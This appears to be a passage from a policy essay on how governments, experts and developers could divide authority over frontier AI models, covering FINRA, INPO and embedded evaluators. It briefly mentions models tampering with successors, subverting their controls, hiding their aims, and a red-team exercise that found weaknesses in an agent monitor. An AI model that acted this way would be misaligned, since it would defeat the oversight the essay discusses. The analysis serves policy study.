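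Even careful outsiders go to work for AI developers or the government. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared in November 2026, one of its writers worked at Anthropic, one of its advisers worked at OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California office that handles incident reports under SB 53. Nothing suggests that any of them behaved improperly, but their moves show how small the pool of knowledgeable people is, and a regulator would have to recruit from it.

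The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to publish the rules, consult openly before changing them and restrict officials' later employment, but not to leave the decision with the companies. A captured regulator may approve a model because the developer wants it approved, and a developer judging its own model has that bias from the start.

### Political misuse

A government that can stop a model can also use that threat to get unrelated concessions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that an administration able to block a lab's revenue could demand changes to what the lab's models are allowed to say. The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares the fear, and imagines a president who gives one party early access to the best model before an election and keeps it from the other.

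The Fable 5 shutdown makes these fears more credible. In March 2026, after Anthropic tried to limit military use of Claude, the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the shutdown had more to do with this feud than with the model. A White House official told Politico that the administration used export controls as a last resort, after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Both explanations may be partly true, but outsiders can't weigh them without a written finding.

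The Atlantic Council piece proposes that the government publish its criteria and write a finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a public model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Commerce officials could act only on a written finding from CAISI. Under these rules, the government could still have stopped Fable 5, but Anthropic could have contested the reasons instead of negotiating in private for 19 days.

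Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic's draft does, gives more protection against a vindictive president but makes a real emergency harder to handle. ARI's plan seems to balance the two better, because an order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Even so, a government determined to punish a company has many other tools, such as contracts and tax audits.

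### Licensing a general-purpose technology

Critics of licensing object that an official who decides whether people may have a frontier model is deciding about all its uses at once, from drafting contracts and writing software to explaining a child's rash to a parent. A drug, by contrast, has a few approved uses, so a regulator can list most of the ways it might kill someone.

In 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, proposed an alternative in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. His proposal would leave AI development unregulated, but frontier developers would have to publish how they test for and reduce dangers, and makers of widely used models would have to publish how they want those models to behave. People harmed by AI could sue under ordinary liability law. States could not pass several kinds of AI law for three years, while the country decided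 what it wanted.

Supporters of licensing reply that a permit need not cover everything a model does. Anthropic's plan lists four dangers, so a regulator under it would have no grounds to object to bad legal advice. The plan also applies only to the largest developers, which Baker Botts describes as those with very large models and either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These limits answer much of the objection, but refusing a permit still blocks the whole model. The government's concern about Fable 5 was hacking, but people who used it to plan lessons lost it too.

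Ball's alternative works well for harms that a court can measure and a company can pay for. It makes sense to leave most uses of AI to the courts and require permission only where the possible damage exceeds what any company could pay.

### When the leader is in another country

All these powers weaken or end at a national border. An American regulator can halt training in Texas but not in Inner Mongolia, and the European Commission can keep a model off the European market but can't stop anyone elsewhere from building it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones. If they took the lead, even the strictest US licensing law would no longer cover the most capable models.

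The June executive order has even less reach. A source told Axios that the framework works because companies want to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about this (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Under its own terms, the framework also does not restrict open models after their release.

The United States has some influence abroad through its control of advanced chips. Amodei would combine rules at home with tighter export controls and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. He puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, according to WPXI. One 60-to-90-day wait would fit within that lead. Whether a second wait, for the next model, would also fit depends on how much Chinese developers slow down too when they have less to copy.

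The Chinese government has reason to distrust American calls for a slower pace. They come from the country that is ahead, alongside measures to limit China's supply of chips, so they can look like a request to stay behind. China has preferred to talk about new institutions, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In September 2026, around a state visit to Washington, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is useful after an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

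China could enforce a slowdown at home if it wanted one. It already requires companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment, mainly to control the chatbots' output.

National authority also raises a problem of legitimacy. When the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, people around the world lost access, and most of them could not vote for the government that made the decision. They would have just as little say if that government permitted a model that later harmed them. The argument that a government answers to the people at risk is therefore true for only some of them.

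### An international inspectorate

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries declare their nuclear material to that agency, and its inspectors visit to check that none has gone missing. If they find a discrepancy, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors could monitor AI development by tracking advanced chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each advanced chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The chip's owner would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check that the training described in those records could have produced the snapshots. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large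 run. Tracking sales is more practical because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

Inspectors could detect that a training run was larger than its owner had declared without an agreed theory of alignment, and without countries revealing everything about their models. But developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, so a fixed limit on computing would gradually let more dangerous models through. A finished model is also easier to steal than a tonne of uranium, because thieves can copy it onto a few drives.

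An inspectorate can also only report what it finds. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had several years of warning but did not prevent the test. With AI the warning might be a few months, so an inspectorate would be much less useful unless its member countries had agreed in advance how to respond.

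### One project for the whole world

If inspectors could not keep several competing projects safe, governments might allow only one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, run the consortium under tight security and share the benefits, while companies could still build narrower systems. Members would no longer race each other, and the consortium could take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. The paper deliberately leaves open the hardest parts, which are how to get countries to agree to the ban and how to enforce it.

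William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to very capable AI, have looked for a form of international governance that a leading country might accept. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the organization that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications network. Votes depended on investment, so the United States began with about 61% of them, but important decisions also needed some support from other members. An AI project on those terms would be easier for the United States to accept than one with equal votes, but harder for China.

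The main objection to any such monopoly is that it would concentrate power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), also written for Forethought, by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might alarm China and intensify the race between countries. A single project could have better security, but it would also be a more attractive target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure how these effects would balance out but tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would give one organisation so much power. Whoever controlled the only very capable AI would have no competitor to expose their failures, and perhaps nobody would be strong enough to resist them. A worldwide project would spread control across more governments, but it would also remove the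 last outside rival.

With a single project, all frontier development would also share the same technical mistakes. Today, if one company's alignment method fails, its rivals may be using a different one, and METR or a competitor may notice the failure. To preserve that disagreement, a monopoly would need separate internal teams that were free to report that the main design was unsafe. Large public projects under pressure to deliver have not always managed this. In 1986, for example, NASA's managers overrode engineers' warnings and launched the space shuttle Challenger.

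Governments have tried before to agree on a monopoly over a dangerous technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all potentially dangerous atomic work. The Americans would give up their bombs only after inspections and controls were in place, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. Each side would have had to trust the other when it was most exposed. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

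## Can the powers be divided between experts, governments and developers?

The Baruch Plan would have given one authority every power over dangerous atomic work. In the United States, by contrast, authority over civilian nuclear power is divided. Plant operators inspect one another's reactors through a private institute, while a government agency licenses the reactors and can shut them down. A similar division for frontier AI might use developers' knowledge without leaving the final decision to them.

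The table compares five ways of dividing the powers. In the two that are decades old, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A third uses embedded evaluators, who have worked inside AI companies since October 2026. The other two are proposals.

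| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a model, broker or plant | Who pays | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, consulting developers at first | The body and federal agencies | Nobody at first; later the body, for US releases | Mostly developers | Not specified |
| FINRA and the SEC | FINRA, with SEC approval | Both | Both | Brokerage firms, for FINRA | The SEC, then the courts |
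| INPO and the NRC | INPO for good practice, the NRC for legal limits | Both | The NRC | Plant operators | The NRC, then the courts |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Evaluators, within agreed limits | The developer | Mostly the evaluators' donors | The developer |
| Licensed private verifiers | Government sets goals, verifiers write detailed rules | The verifier | The verifier or the licensing agency | Usually developers | The licensing agency, then the courts |

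### A standards body for frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the standards body in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be a private organisation under federal supervision, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The industry would provide most of its funding so that the body could pay competitive salaries and buy enough computing power for large tests.

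The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model above certain scores as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its release in the United States, wherever it came from. Developers would help with the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

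This would give experts a way to turn a finding into a refusal, which the UN's scientific panel lacks. It would also let the government use specialists it would struggle to hire. But the plan is vague about who would make the final decision. Hassabis suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", without specifying who would judge that.

A review 30 days before release would also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor while still in internal use. Testing the model alone would miss risks that depend on a company's procedures, such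 as a failure to monitor every place where it runs a model.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy consider this type of body reasonable but think its design will determine whether anyone trusts it. Nguyen used to be the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi held a similar post at the government's main standards institute.

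Their first condition is that different organisations, each with its own funding, should define what "safe" and "tested" mean, build the shared testing tools, and evaluate the models. AI companies could pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium, but no industry money should reach the people who write the definitions.

That seems a sensible division, since a company that helps to pay for a shared test set gains little influence over the pass mark. It would mean changing Hassabis's plan, in which a single body does most of this work with industry funding. Someone outside the industry would also have to pay for the definitions. Congress could, but it has left its existing testing centre, CAISI, short of money.

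Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also worry about access. Companies now grant it release by release, under non-disclosure agreements, so even a well-funded evaluator sees only what the companies choose to show. Guaranteed access to every unreleased frontier model would make the new body one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Allied governments also might not accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards.

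### How FINRA works

In 1938, Congress authorised stockbrokers to regulate themselves under SEC supervision. FINRA took over this work in 2007. If a broker trades needlessly in a customer's account to earn commissions, FINRA's examiners can find the pattern in the firm's records, and its lawyers can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine the broker, suspend them or bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA wrote the rule that the broker broke, but the SEC had to approve it. Firms can't escape FINRA's oversight by resigning from it, because the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong.

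Hassabis would start with voluntary membership and add the legal requirement later. Until then, the body he proposes would have less power than FINRA over a company that refused to cooperate. FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without much loss. A body that depended on five or six AI developers would lose a large share of its budget, and its insight into some of the most important models, if one left.

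FINRA's examiners also know what misconduct looks like. They have centuries of financial fraud to learn from, and they can check a broker's records against a bank's. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that AI has no settled science of assessment, and that a model can change after it passes a test. They add that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a test showing how a model could break into a power grid would.

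Neither FINRA nor the SEC discovered Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in December 2008, although his brokerage was a FINRA member and the SEC had received detailed warnings. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's remit. A standards body that reviewed only public releases would have a similar gap for models that companies use internally.

American law may also limit how much power a private body can have. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI standards body that could keep a company's main product off the market might need similar review by a federal agency.

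### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Later that year, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and check one another's work.

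Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch the operators, read the maintenance records and give the plant a score. INPO keeps the scores from the public, but chief executives see how their companies compare, and the industry's mutual insurer charges poor performers more. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on an INPO advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times that companies accepted this system because an accident at one would destroy public confidence in all.

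INPO cannot close a plant and relies heavily on an agency that can, as the case of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, to little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant was then losing money every day, and INPO's criticism had much more effect. Soon after INPO told the company's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, the top executives left.

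American reactors have performed much better since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than one. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined and there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets gave owners a new reason to keep reactors running. Both overseers missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had allowed the plant to delay an inspection, and its inspector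 general later concluded that wanting to spare the owner expense had influenced the decision.

AI companies would find peer inspection harder than nuclear operators did. Most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods might learn a great deal that would help OpenAI compete. Victor accepts that companies won't want to lend key employees, and suggests that the new body instead hire engineers who are worried about alignment.

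Victor also thinks that self-regulation works when companies fear something worse from the government, and he doubts that the US government can still make a credible threat. The Fable 5 shutdown suggests that the government can at least frighten a company. But officials published no criteria, so a company could not know whether better safety practices would protect it. Nuclear operators, by contrast, could expect more lenient treatment from the NRC if they ran their plants well.

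### Evaluators inside the company

Government examiners work full time at the largest American banks. They have a legal right to see the banks' records, and a banker who lies to them commits a crime. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice and can remove its executives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited this precedent on 12 September when he promised embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

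Bank examiners have powers that embedded evaluators at AI companies lack, but examiners sometimes fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the usual number for similar banks. They had noticed many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outside evaluators the most access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's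 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risk, needs approval to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve whole reports.

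On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their projects are narrower than METR's role at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the company's alignment tests and states that the access is not "employee-like".

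Critics agree with Transluce on that point. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

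The limits on publication are more serious. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish its results on such models. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was such a model. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale researchers warned in December that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

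Both companies choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who come in. But the companies don't always pay the evaluators. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on private donors, charities and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

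Some of the other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. It also names Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined, which counts in its favour, but much of its work at OpenAI looks like ordinary technical help.

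Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees and acknowledges that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It accepts free use of AI models instead of fees. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding through a RAND programme to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges considers this lack of independence the most serious problem, with the lesser objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

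Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank examiners a "malicious lie". Anthropic later conceded that the comparison was imperfect, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic have not been flattering. The October agreement also gave METR stronger rights to publish than Gyges expected. But the complaint about authority is still valid, because if Anthropic ignored a warning, METR could publish it, and Anthropic could respond by ending the arrangement.

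Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. That committee can halt a release, but a dispute can go no further than the board of OpenAI's own non-profit.

Outsiders with good access find things that companies miss. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and discovered several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same result. A law could make this work much more powerful by giving evaluators a right of entry and an agency to report to, without changing how they test models.

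### Licensed private verifiers

A government that cannot hire enough specialists could license private firms to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident. Private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy the services of one. The government would inspect these regulators and withdraw the licence of any that let dangerous models through.

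Competition between verifiers could be useful while nobody knows the best way to test a model. One might study the model's internal workings while another tests whether it misbehaves when given the chance. But developers might prefer whichever verifier was cheapest and most lenient. Lorica (2026) notes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which since the 1890s has tested how electrical products fail.

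Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too, so payment alone can't explain the difference. Fire insurers, who lost money when a faulty product burned down a house, backed the laboratory when it began. The laboratory could also test products by setting fire to them. A verifier of frontier AI would have no comparable test for hidden aims, and insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never occurred.

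Private inspectors may not inspect carefully even if a government has licensed them. European law let medical device makers choose among approved private certifiers, and one of these certified the French manufacturer PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The certifier's inspectors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they arrived. French officials exposed the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

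Good experimental evidence supports changing who selects and pays inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut pollution.

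A licensing agency could use the same method for frontier AI by charging developers a levy and assigning the verifiers itself. This would matter even more than in Gujarat because there are so few developers that a verifier that offended one might lose a fifth of its business. The method would work best for claims that a second team can check, such as whether a model can break into a network.

### An invented case: six votes to five

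In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model that crosses the threshold for doing AI research unaided. The developer presents a safety case for using the model to help build the next one and for releasing it to the public. Of eleven outside reviewers, six accept the safety case and five reject it. A rival will have a similar model in three months.

A vote this close contains very little information. Suppose that one such model in ten is dangerous, and that each reviewer is independently right 60% of the time. Each vote then changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Opposing votes cancel out, so a six-to-five vote is worth the same as one reviewer's vote. The chance that the model is dangerous falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 14.

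The table gives the results for other votes. The last column shows how much worse approving a dangerous model must be than blocking a safe one before refusal becomes the better choice.

| Votes to accept and reject | Chance that the model is dangerous | Refuse if a dangerous model does at least this many times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 8–3 | 1.4% | 68 |
| 6–5 | 6.9% | 13.5 |
| 5–6 | 14.3% | 6 |
| 3–8 | 46% | 1.2 |

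If letting a dangerous model through is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the right decision is to refuse whether the vote is 6–5 or 5–6, and if it is three times as bad, the right decision is to permit the model either way. The deciding vote changes the right decision only when the ratio is between 6 and 13.5. If the reviewers share assumptions, as they probably do, their votes contain even less information. So the result should depend mostly on the default rule, which sets what happens unless enough people object or agree.

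If the developer decides, its board can point out that most reviewers accepted the safety case. Waiting would use up part of the company's three-month lead, while outsiders would bear most of the harm from a mistake, so this system tends to let dangerous models through. The board might still hold back for a few weeks, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. But the rival would decide for itself, and its release might cancel the benefit of waiting. Under a policy like OpenAI's, which allows weaker safeguards once a rival has a dangerous model without comparable protection, the developer might wait only three months.

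**A binding expert committee decides.** Given the same opinions from reviewers, the model goes ahead if a simple majority is enough or if a ban needs eight votes, but not if permission needs eight votes. Requiring eight votes for permission will block many safe models, while requiring eight for a ban will permit many dangerous ones. The committee's decisions at least apply to the rival too, so the three-month gap matters less. But without inspectors, the committee would not know if the developer kept using the model for research after losing the vote.

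**If a government agency decides**, the official in charge knows that a disaster after approval would lead to an inquiry, while few people would notice the benefits lost to a delay. With five experts on record against the model, refusing it is safer for the official's career. An independent agency would therefore tend to hold back safe models. If the developer's rival is Chinese, or the developer has friends in the White House, the official may instead face pressure to approve. A slow agency would permit or ban models by accident, depending on whether developers could go ahead after a deadline or had to wait for an answer.

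**The powers are divided.** Legislators have already decided that the developer must prove its case before using such a model to build another. The reviewers vote on each claim separately, and all five dissenters doubt the same one, that the developer's monitoring will catch 95% of sabotage attempts. The agency lets testing continue on isolated machines but forbids research use and release for six weeks. It assigns verifiers to plant 100 sabotage attempts, while embedded evaluators check that the developer obeys the restrictions. Most of the dissenters may change their minds if the monitor catches 97 of the attempts, and some of the reviewers who accepted the case will probably change theirs if it catches only 70.

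The developer could lose half its lead through the delay, because the rival can prepare for the same test before its own model is ready. A small company might not survive many such delays. The arrangement also works this well only because the reviewers disagree about something testable. If the five dissenters thought the model was hiding its aims and would ignore the planted opportunities, six weeks of testing would not change their minds. The agency would then have to rely on the burden of proof and refuse.

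Dividing the powers can also create too many vetoes. Suppose a model needs approval from the reviewers, a verifier and the agency, and each wrongly rejects 10% of safe models. If their mistakes are independent, at least one will block a safe model 27% of the time. But if each also wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models, all three will approve a dangerous model only 0.1% of the time. If all three rely on test results from the developer, however, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and three approvals may be little more reliable than one.
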